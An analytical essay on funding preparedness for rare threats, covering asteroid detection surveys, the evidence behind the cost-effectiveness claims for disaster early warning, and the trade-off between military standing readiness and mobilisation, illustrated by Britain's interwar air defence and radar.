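- Ramming it with a heavy spacecraft can work on larger objects, depending on their mass.
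- A nuclear explosion could deflect objects up to a few kilometres across.
- Nothing feasible would stop a larger one.

NASA has since tested ramming an asteroid. In September 2022 its DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbital period by about half an hour.

This argument relies on decades of lead time, which a search cannot provide for most long-period comets. These comets take more than 200 years to go round the Sun, so most have never appeared in a modern telescope, and no survey can catalogue them in advance. Astronomers usually discover one only when it is inside the orbit of Jupiter, from where it could reach Earth in about nine months. The 2003 team decided not to design the search around comets, partly because they make up only about 1% of the danger. As a check, the team counted close approaches between 1900 and 2002 and found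 155 asteroids within 15 million km of Earth but only two long-period comets. For objects larger than 5 km, which are the ones that could cause mass extinctions, comets and asteroids may pose nearly equal threats.

### What the 2017 update changed

Fourteen years later, NASA asked a new team, again led by Stokes, the same questions. The recommended target stayed at 140 metres, but much of the reasoning behind it had changed. In *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization*, Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017) estimated the danger from objects that would still be undiscovered in 2023 at about 180 casualties a year. They also tended to write of "characterizing" risk rather than eliminating it, which is more accurate because telescopes can find and track asteroids but can't stop them.

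| | 2003 study | 2017 update |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining casualties a year | about 300 | about 180 |
| Share from blast on land | 17% | about 5% |
| Share from tsunamis | 53% | about 1% |
| Share from global effects | 30% | about 95% |
| Cost of reaching the target | $236–397 million | $750 million–$2 billion |
| Time needed | 7–20 years | 9–25 years |
| Space telescope | optional | required |

The estimated threat from tsunamis had fallen to almost nothing. In 2003, the first team had already mentioned an argument that waves from small impacts would break on the continental shelf before they reached the coast.

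The drop in estimated casualties from smaller impacts matters more than Stokes and colleagues' summary suggests. In 2003, impacts too small to have global effects accounted for about 200 of the 300 estimated yearly casualties, and they were the reason for a new survey. By 2017 they accounted for only about 10 of 180. The 2017 update valued all the remaining danger at $757 million a year. If that value is divided in proportion to casualties, the smaller impacts account for roughly $40 million a year, and a survey costing $750 million to $2 billion would take about 20 to 50 years to repay itself from them alone. Finding the missing large asteroids would repay it within about three years. The survey still looks worth its cost, but now mainly because a telescope that can find 140-metre asteroids will also find the remaining large ones.

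### A mandate without money

Congress adopted the 140-metre target in 2005. The George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least that size by 2020, but provided no money for the search. In 2007, NASA sent Congress an analysis of the options and said it could not start a new programme because of budget constraints.

Five years after the act, the National Research Council found that the administration had requested no new funds for the survey and that Congress had appropriated none. The country was spending about $4 million a year on the search, all from NASA's existing budget. The council's committee concluded that the 2020 deadline could not be met.

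Congress had asked for the best way to finish. The committee replied that there was no single best way, since the answer depended on how much the country cared about speed, cost and risk. It compared the spending to insurance, with the premiums going entirely towards preventing the accident, and described what three sizes of premium would buy:

- At $10 million a year, existing surveys and radar observations could continue, with $2 million left over for research. The 140-metre survey would never be finished.
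- At $50 million a year, the country could support a large ground-based telescope and finish the survey by 2030. The National Research Council thought this level would be necessary for only about four years.
- At $250 million a year for somewhat under a decade, it could add a back-up search system and test a deflection in space.

The first of these levels was two and a half times what the country was spending, but it would still not have guaranteed a date for finishing the job.

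Part of the difficulty was that nobody knew what the bigger options would cost. Spaceflight Now reported that adapting a planned telescope in Chile for asteroid detection would cost about $125 million. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory estimated that a half-metre infrared space telescope would cost $600 million to $650 million, while the independent estimate in the National Research Council's appendix was $550 million to $1.8 billion. The committee trusted the estimates so little that it did not use them to reach its conclusions.

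NASA eventually committed to a space telescope, NEO Surveyor. Like the design the laboratory had priced, it has a half-metre infrared telescope, but its orbit is different. When NASA confirmed the project in 2022, it set a budget of about $1.2 billion and promised a launch by June 2028. The plan is to find two thirds of the 140-metre objects within five years of starting work, so the search will probably reach 90% in the mid to late 2030s. The telescope in Chile, now called the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, released its first images in 2025 and should help.

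Astronomers have found well over 90% of the objects larger than 1 km, so they met the 1998 goal, a few years late. By 2025, five years after the legal deadline, they had found a little under half of the estimated 25,000 objects larger than 140 metres.

### The 2024 YR4 alarm

The system had its most serious test so far in early 2025. On 27 December 2024, a survey telescope in Chile detected the asteroid 2024 YR4. Within weeks, astronomers calculated that it had a slightly more than 1% chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. That was high enough for the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and institutes that share asteroid data, to issue a formal notice. The chance rose to 3.1% on 18 February, the highest ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, then fell to 0.004% six days later.

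The rise and sudden fall are normal when tracking works well, though they may look like a mistake. Suppose the asteroid could pass anywhere in a strip 100 Earths wide, and Earth is somewhere in the strip. The chance of a hit is about 1%. Better measurements narrow the strip to 33 Earths. If Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3%, even though the asteroid has not changed course. Further measurements then usually leave Earth outside the strip, and the chance drops to nearly zero. About 97 of every 100 asteroids that trigger an alarm at 3% should miss Earth.

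The episode went well in terms of lead time. Astronomers had a usable warning almost eight years ahead, and a planning group of space agencies had begun to discuss a response before the danger passed. The outcome was also partly luck, because the asteroid was moving away and would soon be too faint to see until 2028. If the measurements had been a little worse, the agencies might have had to choose between preparing a mission against a 3% chance of impact and waiting three years, which would have left only four before the possible impact.

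Nobody saw the asteroid until two days after its closest approach, because it came from the direction of the Sun, where telescopes on the ground can't look. It was about 60 metres across, which is large enough to wreck a city but too small for the 140-metre mandate. The 2003 team had expected a survey built for 140-metre objects to also catalogue about half of those around 50 metres.

### Why asteroids are an easy case

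Planners can make this calculation with less argument than for almost any other threat. Most disputes about unseen dangers are about probability, but several telescope surveys give roughly the same estimate of the number of objects, although the craters on the Moon suggest fewer small ones. The damage estimates are much less certain, as the sharp fall in the tsunami figures showed. But the search cost so little compared with the expected harm that even the lowest estimate in the 2003 study justified it, so nobody had to agree on the exact number.

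Asteroids also don't change course to avoid detection when telescopes improve. Gravity and sunlight alter their orbits slowly enough for astronomers to track the changes, so a result from ten years ago is still useful today.

The largest advantage of an asteroid survey is that, unlike river monitoring, its main job can be largely finished. Most of the cost comes before the catalogue is complete, and the benefits continue after the survey stops. The 2003 team counted those later benefits for up to a hundred years. However, a catalogue that is 90% complete would still lack about 2,000 hazardous objects larger than 140 metres, and comets will continue to arrive without warning. The National Research Council therefore wanted the sky to be watched indefinitely, and gave stable funding for that modest task priority over more expensive programmes.

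## Do weather, flood and tsunami warnings repay their cost?

Asteroids hit too rarely for anyone to check whether watching for them saves lives. Storms and floods kill people every year, so the evidence for weather warnings ought to be much better. People who ask governments to pay for them mostly rely on three figures:

- A day's notice of a storm cuts the damage by 30%.
- Spending $800 million on warning systems in developing countries avoids losses of $3 billion to $16 billion a year.
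- Disaster mortality is about eight times higher in countries with poor warning coverage than in countries with good coverage.

The first two figures became famous through *Adapt Now* (2019), by the Global Commission on Adaptation, whose leaders included former UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon. Inside Climate News' *Benefits of Investing in Climate Adaptation Far Outweigh Costs, Commission Says* reported both at the time. Heads of international organisations repeated them during the COVID-19 pandemic in WRI's *Why Disaster Preparedness Cannot Wait*, and UNDRR still displays them with no source alongside. The third figure comes from UN status reports.

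Weather warnings probably repay their cost, often many times over, but these three figures are much weaker evidence for that than their popularity suggests.

### What a day's notice can save

People can't move a house or a road out of the way of a flood, so a warning mostly saves what they can carry, drive or switch off. *A cost effective solution to reduce disaster losses in developing countries*, a 2012 paper by the World Bank economist Hallegatte, cites a German study in which movable contents made up a third of flood damage in homes, 80% in manufacturing and 10% in infrastructure. A day's notice is therefore worth much more to a factory owner than to a highways department.

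Estimates of the saving vary widely. Day (1970) studied urban homes in the Susquehanna basin in the eastern United States and found that the losses avoided approach 35% once the lead time exceeds 36 hours. Carsell and colleagues (2004) put the reduction at more than 50% with 48 hours' notice. Tapsell and colleagues (2008) estimated that early warning and the measures people took in response had reduced flood costs by only 6%.

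The 2002 floods in Saxony help explain the gap. The authorities sent a warning 20 hours ahead, but 45% of businesses did not receive it from them directly. Nearly 70% of businesses took emergency measures anyway, often because somebody had told them informally. They fully protected only 7% of their equipment and partly protected another 75%. Among residents along the Elbe and Danube who did nothing that summer, 65% said they had heard too late.

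The 30% figure fits within this range and might derive from a curve like Day's. If so, it originally applied to American riverside homes with a day and a half of notice. The Commission applied it to storms. WMO's *Climate Adaptation Summit* credits the Commission with a version that also covers heatwaves, and UNDRR's version names no hazard. Heatwaves mainly harm people and crops, and moving household goods upstairs protects neither.

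The 30% saving is also for a single flood that forecasters predicted. If they predict half of all floods, saving 30% on each of those cuts the yearly total by 15%.

*Beyond lives saved*, by Baker, Srivastava and Schmeising Barnes, cites a study with a far higher estimate, that efficient warning could have avoided more than 80% of the economic damage from a cyclone in Samoa. That is hard to believe, since most of what a cyclone wrecks can't be moved to safety.

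### Where the $800 million comes from

The $800 million matches a number in Hallegatte's paper. He assumed that a developing country could get adequate forecasts, warnings and evacuation orders for about $50 million over five years, and multiplied by 80 countries. (He gives the five-year total as $2 billion, but 80 times $50 million is $4 billion, or $800 million a year.) He then added as much as $200 million a year for training and rounded the total to $1 billion a year. The cost is low because richer countries already pay for the satellites and global weather models.

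His benefits come in three parts, in millions of dollars a year:

| Benefit | Low | High | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property saved | 300 | 2,000 | Warnings save the same share of GDP as in Europe |
| Lives saved | 700 | 3,500 | Warnings cut the death rate by about half |
| Everyday economic gains | 3,000 | 30,000 | Forecasts add 0.1% to 1% to output in weather-sensitive industries |

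For property, he started with European floods, which cost about €4 billion a year. In his low estimate, warnings cut losses by 10% in half of the floods, and in his high estimate they cut losses by 50% in three quarters. He did similar sums for storms and got a saving of 0.003% to 0.017% of GDP. He then assumed that the poorest countries already get 10% of this benefit, lower-middle-income countries 20% and upper-middle-income countries 50%, and counted the rest as the gain from better services.

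Because this method ties benefits to GDP, its estimate of the property that warnings save in the poorest countries is very small, at $11 million to $62 million a year in total. If each country's system costs $10 million a year, even the higher figure would pay for only six countries. The case for warnings there has to rest on saving lives and helping farmers.

For lives, Hallegatte took the 43,000 people a year whom extreme weather killed in developing countries between 1970 and 2011, or 7.5 per million. He assumed that good warnings and evacuation would lower the rate to 4 per million. This is a judgement, informed by Bangladesh and by the lower rate in rich countries. He gives the saving as 23,000 lives a year, although his own rates imply about 20,000. (The 23,000 is roughly the number who would still die.)

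He valued each of those lives at $30,000 to $150,000, following the guidelines of the project he was writing for. NASA's asteroid team used $1.6 million per life. At that value, 20,000 lives would be worth about $32 billion a year, as much as the high estimates for property and everyday gains combined.

The Commission's range of $3 billion to $16 billion doesn't match Hallegatte's figures. His estimate of savings from disasters alone is $1 billion to $5.5 billion a year, about a third of the Commission's range at either end. Including everyday gains raises his estimate to between $4 billion and $36 billion, but most of that total comes from the everyday gains, not avoided disaster losses. It would therefore be wrong to quote the $800 million and the $3 billion to $16 billion as the cost and benefit from his calculation.

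His flood figures also leave out the cost of false alarms, which he concedes is wrong for large evacuations. He knew of no published study that had found weather information to have no economic effect, and he warns that the evidence may be biased because such studies may not get published.

On his lowest assumptions, avoided disaster losses just about cover the cost. On his highest, which include everyday gains, the benefits are more than 35 times the cost. He offered these figures as orders of magnitude, to be followed by local studies, whose results vary even more. Subbiah and colleagues (2008) looked at nine cases in Asia and found benefit-cost ratios from 0.93 to more than 500, with only one below 1. A World Bank study of Tunis is more useful to a finance ministry because it compared warnings with the alternatives. Warnings there returned more than five times their cost, compared with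 one to two times for physical defences and for strengthening buildings.

### Does good coverage cut deaths by a factor of eight?

The eightfold figure comes from a comparison that UNDRR and WMO published in 2022, which *UN warns that half the world is not prepared* (Symonds, 2022) reported that October. By 2024 the ratio had fallen to nearly six. The latest status report puts it at 6.1 and finds 3.2 times fewer people affected by disasters in the better-covered countries, according to allAfrica's *From Japan to Rwanda, Early Warnings Are Saving Lives* (2026). Warnings presumably didn't get worse between 2022 and 2024, but countries can move between groups as their scores change, and each edition can cover different disasters.

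The comparison is between countries with "substantial to comprehensive" systems and countries with "limited to moderate" ones. News reports sometimes describe it instead as a comparison between countries with and without warnings, as ABC Color's *La mortalidad en los países con sistemas de alerta temprana por desastres* (2026) did.

Either way, it's a correlation. Europa Press' *El 70% de los países tiene sistemas de alerta temprana* quotes the 2026 report as calling it a strong one. Rich countries tend to have better warnings, but they also have sturdier houses, drains, dikes and hospitals, which also save lives. In Hallegatte's data, the weather death rate in developing countries is 3.4 times the rate in developed ones, without taking warning systems into account. WMO's 2025 edition adds that countries with more advanced strategies for reducing disaster risk also have more comprehensive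 warning systems, so governments with better warnings tend to be taking other useful measures too.

Hallegatte, who was arguing for more spending, thought that warnings and evacuation might cut deaths by a factor of just under two. That is far less than a factor of six or eight, but it would still be an excellent result.

### Cyclones in Bangladesh

Following one country over time helps separate the effect of warnings from the effect of wealth. The usual example is Bangladesh, where Cyclone Gorky killed more than 140,000 people in 1991 and Cyclone Sidr, which Hallegatte treats as similar, killed about 3,400 in 2007. He relies on Paul (2009), who studied why so few people died in Sidr.

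Bangladesh had set up its Cyclone Preparedness Programme in 1972, and when Cyclone Gorky struck in 1991, about 60% of households knew it was coming. Afterwards the government and the Red Crescent improved the forecasts and doubled the number of volunteers who spread the warnings. When Cyclone Sidr approached, volunteers used megaphones and loudspeakers on bicycles, and knocked on doors. More than 85% of households heard the warning, and 3.2 million of the 8 million people on the coast left their homes, although only about 60% of the shelters were usable.

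The warnings can't account for all of the fall in deaths, which was about 97%. If nobody had evacuated in 1991 and the 40% who left in 2007 were a random sample of people on the coast, evacuation would have cut deaths by 40%. The real effect was probably larger, because the people in most danger had the most reason to go. But some of the fall must have come from other changes, such as the stronger buildings that Inside Climate News mentions alongside the warnings and shelters. Luck also played a part, since Sidr came ashore near the Sundarbans, a mangrove forest where few people live.

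The comparison does show fairly well that the sensors were not the main problem in 1991. Most households had the warning, but many people had nowhere safe to go or didn't believe they needed to leave. Bangladesh and India have kept working on both problems. According to WRI, they moved more than three million people before Cyclone Amphan in 2020, and the deaths numbered in the dozens.

Smaller cases sometimes make it easier to isolate the effect of a warning. Before the 2002 floods in the Gard, in southern France, forecasts let the authorities move 22 of the country's 26 rescue helicopters into the area. Local emergency services thought this saved about a hundred lives, compared with sending the helicopters after the flood had begun. They were judging their own work, but on a narrow question. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that the heat action plan in Ahmedabad, India, prevents 1,190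 deaths a year. They also cite a benefit-cost ratio of 2.0 to 3.3 for Adelaide's heat warnings, with the benefits coming from fewer ambulance calls and hospital admissions.

None of this evidence comes from controlled experiments, which would be hard to run because no government will withhold cyclone warnings from half of its villages.

### The Indian Ocean tsunami

Bangladesh learned from repeated storms. Large tsunamis in the Indian Ocean are much rarer, though people had long known about them. Waves from the eruption of Krakatoa killed more than 30,000 people in 1883.

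The Pacific had a warning system because destructive tsunamis had struck it more recently. A tsunami killed about 160 people in Hawaii in 1946, and the United States opened a warning centre there in 1949. In 1960 an earthquake in Chile sent waves that killed people as far away as Japan, and Pacific governments then agreed to share a system. By 2004 it had seismometers, sea-level gauges, a few pressure sensors on the deep sea floor, and an office in each member country to receive warnings.

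The Indian Ocean had no equivalent, so when the Sumatra earthquake struck that December, the staff in Hawaii had nobody to call.

The waves took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka and India, and about seven to reach Somalia. People there could have walked inland in that time, so even a modest regional system with sirens and a few drills could have saved many lives. In Aceh, at the northern end of Sumatra, the waves arrived within about half an hour. More than two thirds of the dead were Indonesian, and a warning sent through a distant centre would have reached most of them too late or left them only minutes to run.

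The warning that could have worked in Aceh was the earthquake itself. Families on Simeulue, an island close to the epicentre, had passed down the story of a tsunami in 1907 and the advice to run uphill when the ground shakes. Seven of the roughly 78,000 islanders died in the 2004 tsunami.

In 2005 governments agreed, through UNESCO's oceanographic commission, to build a tsunami warning system for the Indian Ocean, and centres in Australia, India and Indonesia have issued its alerts since 2011. Keeping it running is a permanent expense, partly because ships must visit the deep-sea buoys regularly. When a tsunami hit the Indonesian city of Palu in 2018, the country's own buoys had been out of order for years.

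ESCAP, the UN's commission for Asia and the Pacific, has a trust fund for tsunami, disaster and climate preparedness. Baker and colleagues, who work at ESCAP, report a Swiss-funded study in which 20 years of the fund's investments returned $3.70 to $5.50 for each dollar. The return covers more than tsunami warning. The fund helped set up a regional centre that now supports 62 countries with warnings of many kinds, which spreads the cost of the tsunami work over hazards that occur every year.

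The Pacific system had a large test in July 2025, when a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. The centre in Hawaii sent its first messages within 10 minutes. Japan evacuated about 1.9 million people, and Ecuador moved more than 2,300 out of danger in the Galápagos hours before waves of about 1.3 metres arrived, according to allAfrica. The messages got through, but nobody knows how many lives they saved, because nobody knows how many people would otherwise have been on the shore.

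### Will everyone have a warning by 2027?

UNDRR and WMO reported in November 2026 that 136 countries, or 70%, have some multi-hazard early warning capability, up from 119 in March 2025. If about 17 more countries gain it each year, the rest will need more than three years, but the deadline of the UN's Early Warnings for All initiative is only about a year after the report.

Coverage in this sense can also mean rather little. Europa Press gives some of the harder numbers from the same report:

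- In June 2026, 38 countries had fully working cell broadcast, which sends an alert to every phone in an area, and another 17 were close to finishing it.
- In 2025, 52% of WMO's members shared data from at least one station that met the standard for the global observing network, up from 37% in 2023.
- Africa added 11 countries in a year and reached 77% coverage. Small island states have the lowest coverage, and the least developed countries have the least complete systems.

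In August 2026 a glacial flood in Nepal killed more than 1,000 people. Communities downstream had received little or no notice, ABC Color reported.

Funders mobilised about $2 billion for the initiative between 2022 and 2025, roughly two thirds of the $3.1 billion in its action plan, if both figures cover the same things. That is about $500 million a year, well below Hallegatte's figure of $800 million in 2012 prices.

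Until recently nobody could add up this spending properly. CREWS (2026), an initiative that finances warning systems in poor countries, reports that a review of the funding led to a public dashboard with common categories. Nine of the 11 development banks and climate funds that helped design the categories agreed to report their spending.

The shared equipment that makes national systems cheap also needs funding. In May 2026 WMO began seeking at least $100 million over five years for global monitoring and forecasting, according to WAM's *WMO seeks to mobilise $100 mn* (2026). Hallegatte could leave out most of the cost of shared equipment because others were already paying for it. If they stop, every national system that depends on that equipment will get worse.

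More of the money now pays for action as well as forecasts. On 146 occasions in 2025, agencies released reserved funds before a disaster had struck or fully developed. They spent about $120 million and reached 9.6 million people, or roughly $12.50 per person.

### What common hazards can teach about rare ones

Forecasters of frequent hazards get practice because they make a prediction every day and soon find out whether it was right. WAM reports that a five-day forecast is now as accurate as a three-day forecast was 20 years ago. Meteorologists also learn their hit rates and false-alarm rates this way, but for a rare danger those rates are mostly guesses. A rare danger also may not allow the second and third attempts that Bangladesh had.

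The lesson about the last stage of a warning probably carries over better. In Saxony and Bangladesh, losses depended heavily on whether people heard the alarm and had something useful they could do. There is no obvious reason why that would matter less for an unfamiliar threat, and it may matter more, because people who have seen a flood know roughly how to behave in one.

Warnings are sometimes better suited to rare events than to common ones. Hallegatte points out that parts of Mumbai flood almost every year, and the city can't evacuate them several times a year. It needs better drains for those floods, and warnings and evacuation for exceptional rain that no affordable drain could carry away.

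The benefit-cost ratios are the hardest part of this evidence to apply to other threats. Between 75% and 85% of the total benefit in Hallegatte's estimate comes from ordinary days, when farmers use forecasts to choose a planting date and power companies use them to plan for demand. A weather service therefore benefits millions of people even in a year without a disaster, while a tsunami centre benefits few, though it can share seismometers with the earthquake service and tide gauges with ports. Anyone planning to monitor a danger that has never occurred should look for similar everyday uses, because without them the whole cost has to be justified by an event that may not happen in the lifetime of the people paying.

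## Should capacity be built up steadily or mobilised when a warning comes?

Bangladesh maintains a permanent force of cyclone volunteers because storms come often and volunteers are cheap. An army costs far more and may go decades without fighting a large war. Defence planners have therefore long argued about how much of it to keep ready and how much to create once a war looks likely.

In *Military Readiness* (1995), the political scientist Richard Betts separated three things that people tend to run together when they call an army "ready":

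- Operational readiness is the ability to fight at once, with units that already have their people, equipment and training.
- Structural readiness is the number of organised units, including those that exist but need time to prepare.
- Mobilisation readiness consists of the plans and arrangements that shorten the time needed to create large new forces. Betts called it "the readiness to get ready".

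The Soviet army of the early 1980s kept its divisions at three levels of readiness, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Shortchanging Military Readiness*. Seventy were near full strength and could deploy immediately. Another 55 had 50% to 70% of their people, with most of their equipment in storage, and needed 30 days to prepare. A further 60 had at most a third of their people and needed 90 to 120 days. All 185 counted towards structural readiness, but only 70 were operationally ready. Forming any new division from nothing would have depended on mobilisation readiness.

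Readiness now and readiness later compete for the same money. Galvin (2023), in *'Just in Case' versus 'Just in Time'*, describes an army that needs ten brigades for its war plans and has fifteen. It can keep ten fully ready and let the other five decline. Or it can let the ten slip to 80% readiness, so that they need 30 days to deploy, and spend the savings on modern equipment for the other five. Full readiness is better if war comes next week, and modernising is probably better if it comes in ten years.

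Betts considers an army structurally ready if it can turn potential strength into actual strength between the decision to do so and the time that strength is needed. This is close to comparing response time with lead time, except that Betts counts the available time from the decision rather than the warning. If a government gets two years of warning and takes one to decide, it has one year left to build up its forces.

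Spending under the incremental model goes mainly to operational and structural readiness, while the mobilisation model relies on mobilisation readiness built on a small standing force.

### The case for waiting and the case for building early

People who prefer to wait point out that readiness fades quickly. In 1989 the strategist Edward Luttwak, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, argued that readiness "is purchased day by day for that day, and has little lasting value". A tank crew that trained hard last year has to train again this year and burn more fuel. Training also wears out people and equipment, so an army can't stay at its peak for long. If it puts off buying new equipment to pay for training, much of what it owns gets old at the same time, which Betts called "bloc obsolescence", and the cost of parts and repairs rises.

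In 1989, Luttwak wanted the Pentagon to cut training, fuel and spare parts and invest in longer-term programmes, because he thought the Soviet government could not start a war without a long effort to prepare its public. He was probably right about the Soviet Union. But Iraq invaded Kuwait the next year, and the United States needed troops it could send straight away.

Standing capacity may also fit the wrong threat. American forces went into Iraq in 2003 prepared for major combat and won that part quickly. Morgado (2014), in *Reconstitution as a Guiding Principle to US Army Force Structure*, notes that they then took nearly three years to adapt fully to the other kinds of operation the war required. In 2021 the heads of the US Air Force and Marine Corps made a similar complaint in *Redefine Readiness or Lose*, published by War on the Rocks, asking what American forces' readiness had done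 to deter China from building 10,000-foot runways and ammunition stores on islands in the South China Sea.

In 1956 the economist Klaus Knorr, whom Morgado quotes, gave what may be the best argument for waiting. He wrote that it is less wasteful to keep a balanced force fairly small until the need to expand is urgent and planners can see more clearly what they need. This applies the idea of quasi-option value to armies, because a government that buys tanks later knows more about which tanks to buy.

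Those who prefer to build early answer that mobilisation needs three things that may all be missing.

Mobilisation takes time. Knorr himself thought expanding a very small force could take many years, because somebody first has to train the officers who will train everyone else. Even a large army grows slowly. General Raymond Odierno, then the US Army's chief of staff, said it had taken 32 months to enlarge the army for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, with the support of the president and Congress.

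Mobilising when a warning comes depends on leaders accepting the warning. They have to raise taxes or borrow, and perhaps conscript people, on evidence that opponents often dispute, even when it is good. An adversary may also treat mobilisation as preparation for an attack, as governments did in 1914.

Mobilisation also needs an existing base to expand. Officers who command skeleton units lose their skills, equipment in storage goes out of date, and factories that stop production lose their experienced workers. *What It Takes to Mobilize for War* (Harrison, 2026) describes a dinner in 1993 at which the US defence secretary told the heads of the big arms companies that there were too many companies. They merged until only five or six large contractors were left. That saved money on half-full factories, but a country uses their spare capacity to increase production in a war.

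### What each model costs

A simple calculation makes these arguments easier to compare. As before, p is the chance that the threat arrives in a given year. The other quantities are:

- L is the loss if the country is unprotected when the threat arrives.
- R is the loss that remains even if it is protected.
- s is the yearly cost of standing capacity.
- b is the yearly cost of the small base.
- M is the cost of mobilising.
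- q is the chance that the warning comes and leaders accept it in time.

The incremental model costs, in an average year:

s + p·R

The mobilisation model costs:

b + p·(M + (1 − q)·L + q·R)

M doesn't depend on q because a country that gets its warning too late still mobilises, but only after suffering the full loss.

Suppose the threat arrives in 2% of years. In millions of dollars, L is 1,000, R is 200, M is 100 and b is 1. The incremental model then costs s + 4, and standing capacity is worth buying if s + 4 is less than the cost of mobilisation.

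| q | Yearly cost of the mobilisation model | Most that standing capacity is worth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.6 | 13.4 | 9.4 |
| 0.3 | 18.2 | 14.2 |

A government that trusts its warnings and expects to act on them should pay up to 4.6 a year for standing capacity. A government that expects to miss or ignore most warnings should pay up to 14.2 a year, about three times as much, for protection against the same threat.

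The incremental model will often look wasteful in hindsight, even when it's the right choice. On average, the threat takes 50 years to arrive. At 4.6 a year, the country spends 230 on standing capacity over that time, more than twice what it would cost to mobilise, and then still loses 200, for a total of 430. Under the mobilisation model with q = 0.9, it spends 50 on the base and 100 on mobilising, and its expected loss is 280. The total is again 430, but over the first 49 years the incremental model costs nearly five times as much as the mobilisation model.

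Without a reliable warning, a mobilisation plan is little better than no plan. Doing nothing costs 20 a year (2% of 1,000). The mobilisation model costs only slightly less when q = 0.3, and more when q is below about 0.19, because the country pays for a base and a late mobilisation that rarely help.

The formulas leave out false mobilisations, and counting them strengthens the case for standing capacity. If leaders mobilise needlessly once every 20 years, that adds about 5 a year to the cost of the mobilisation model. With q = 0.9, standing capacity would then be worth up to about 9.6 a year instead of 4.6. Leaders can usually raise q by accepting weaker evidence, but they will then mobilise needlessly more often. Smoke alarms involve the same trade-off, but a false mobilisation costs much more than a false alarm.

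They also assume that standing capacity works when the threat arrives, which favours it too much. Suppose it fits the threat only with probability g, and is useless otherwise. The most it can be worth each year, ignoring false mobilisations, becomes:

b + p·M + p·(g − q)·(L − R) = 3 + 16·(g − q)

If g is 0.7 and q is 0.9, this is slightly below zero, so the country should not accept standing capacity in place of its plan to mobilise, even for free. If g is 0.7 and q is 0.3, standing capacity is worth up to 9.4 a year. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is therefore about whether capacity built today is more likely to fit the threat than a warning is to arrive and be believed in time. Planners should build early if they expect a familiar enemy and slow politicians, and wait if they expect an unfamiliar enemy and have good sensors.

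### The Ten Year Rule

Britain tried some of both approaches between the world wars. In August 1919 the War Cabinet told the armed services to assume that the British Empire would fight no great war for ten years. In 1928 Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, persuaded ministers to change this Ten Year Rule so that the ten years restarted every day unless somebody decided otherwise. Ministers dropped the rule in March 1932, after Japan had attacked China, but warned that the country was still too poor to rearm freely.

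As a forecast, the rule was correct for most of its life. War came 20 years after ministers adopted it and 11 years after they made the ten-year period roll forward. Its weakness was that it gave the country ten years to prepare only if somebody noticed when those years had started. When ministers dropped the rule, war was seven and a half years away, and they did little for the first two.

Historians disagree about how much harm the rule did. A. J. P. Taylor thought that Britain's air defence was "despised and neglected" between the wars. Jordan, in *The Air Defence of Great Britain*, rejects this, drawing on work by John Ferris and John Alexander. Ferris considers British air defence in 1934 the best in the world. Jordan adds that the rule may have helped the Royal Air Force (RAF), because it favoured machines over manpower, and that the RAF arguably suffered more when ministers abandoned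 it.

Some caution is needed because Jordan was writing in the RAF's own journal about one of its great successes. The army, which the War Cabinet had told in 1919 not to expect to send a force abroad, did much worse, and had only four divisions in France by mid-October 1939. But Jordan's evidence on air defence is fairly strong, since ministers approved a large expansion while the rule was in force.

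In January 1920 the RAF disbanded the last squadron whose job was to defend Britain from the air. Only France had bombers within range, and nobody seriously expected a French attack. By April there was one squadron again, flying fighters left over from the war. Then Britain and France quarrelled over German reparations, officials compared the sizes of the two air forces, and in 1923 the government announced a home defence force of 52 squadrons, 17 of them fighters. After the Locarno Treaties of 1925 reduced tension in Europe, the government slowed the expansion, and by the end of 1933 only 42 squadrons existed.

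The RAF bought more than aircraft with this money, which Jordan puts at £500,000 in 1923–24. During the First World War, London's defenders had learned to pass on a report of a raid within a minute and get fighters into the air within five more. In the 1920s the RAF and the War Office expanded that system with 18 groups of observer posts linked to control centres. They also built sound mirrors, large curved walls that concentrated the noise of distant engines. In 1934 exercises, the mirrors located every raid on the areas they covered, but sometimes only when the bombers were too close.

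### Radar

The mirrors' poor range was one reason to look for something better. Late in 1934 the Air Ministry set up a scientific committee on air defence under the chemist Henry Tizard. The ministry also asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, whether radio waves could work as a death ray. His assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that they couldn't, but thought they might bounce off an aircraft strongly enough to reveal its position.

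The ministry proposed a grant of £10,000, provided someone first showed that the idea worked. Bournemouth University's *The Daventry Demonstration* describes the test on 26 February 1935. Wilkins set up a receiver in a van near a powerful BBC transmitter at Daventry, in the English Midlands, and an old bomber flew past several times at different heights. He detected echoes from the plane up to eight miles away, and the ministry released the money.

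This was about a fiftieth of the air defence spending of 1923–24, and the ministry committed it only after a cheaper test. The government kept buying in stages, approving the first five stations at the end of 1935 and the full Chain Home network in 1937. In 1936, before the stations were ready, RAF pilots at Biggin Hill began practising interceptions with simulated radar reports. When war broke out in September 1939, about 20 stations covered the east and south coasts, and they could often detect aircraft 80 miles away or more.

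People sometimes cite radar as a triumph of foresight, so it's worth checking how much of the German threat was visible at each step.

| Date | Decision | How visible the German air threat was |
|---|---|---|
| 1919 | Adopt the Ten Year Rule | Not visible, because the peace treaty banned a German air force |
| 1923 | Plan 52 squadrons for home defence | Barely visible: a few people worried about German civil aircraft, but most planners had France in mind |
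| 1925 | Slow the plan down | Fading, as Germany signed the Locarno Treaties |
| 1932 | Drop the Ten Year Rule | Still faint: the main worry was Japan |
| 1934 | Set up the Tizard Committee | Visible in outline: Hitler was in power and Germany was rearming in secret |
| February 1935 | Test radar at Daventry | Clear to officials, though Germany announced its air force only the next month |
| 1937 | Approve the full Chain Home network | Obvious to anyone who read a newspaper |

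Radar was therefore a quick and well-judged response to a warning. The observer posts and control rooms are a better example of paying before the threat was visible. The RAF built them when the only enemy within range was France, and in the mid-1930s it turned the same system to face Germany. When radar arrived, officers already knew how to collect reports, plot a raid and send fighters to meet it.

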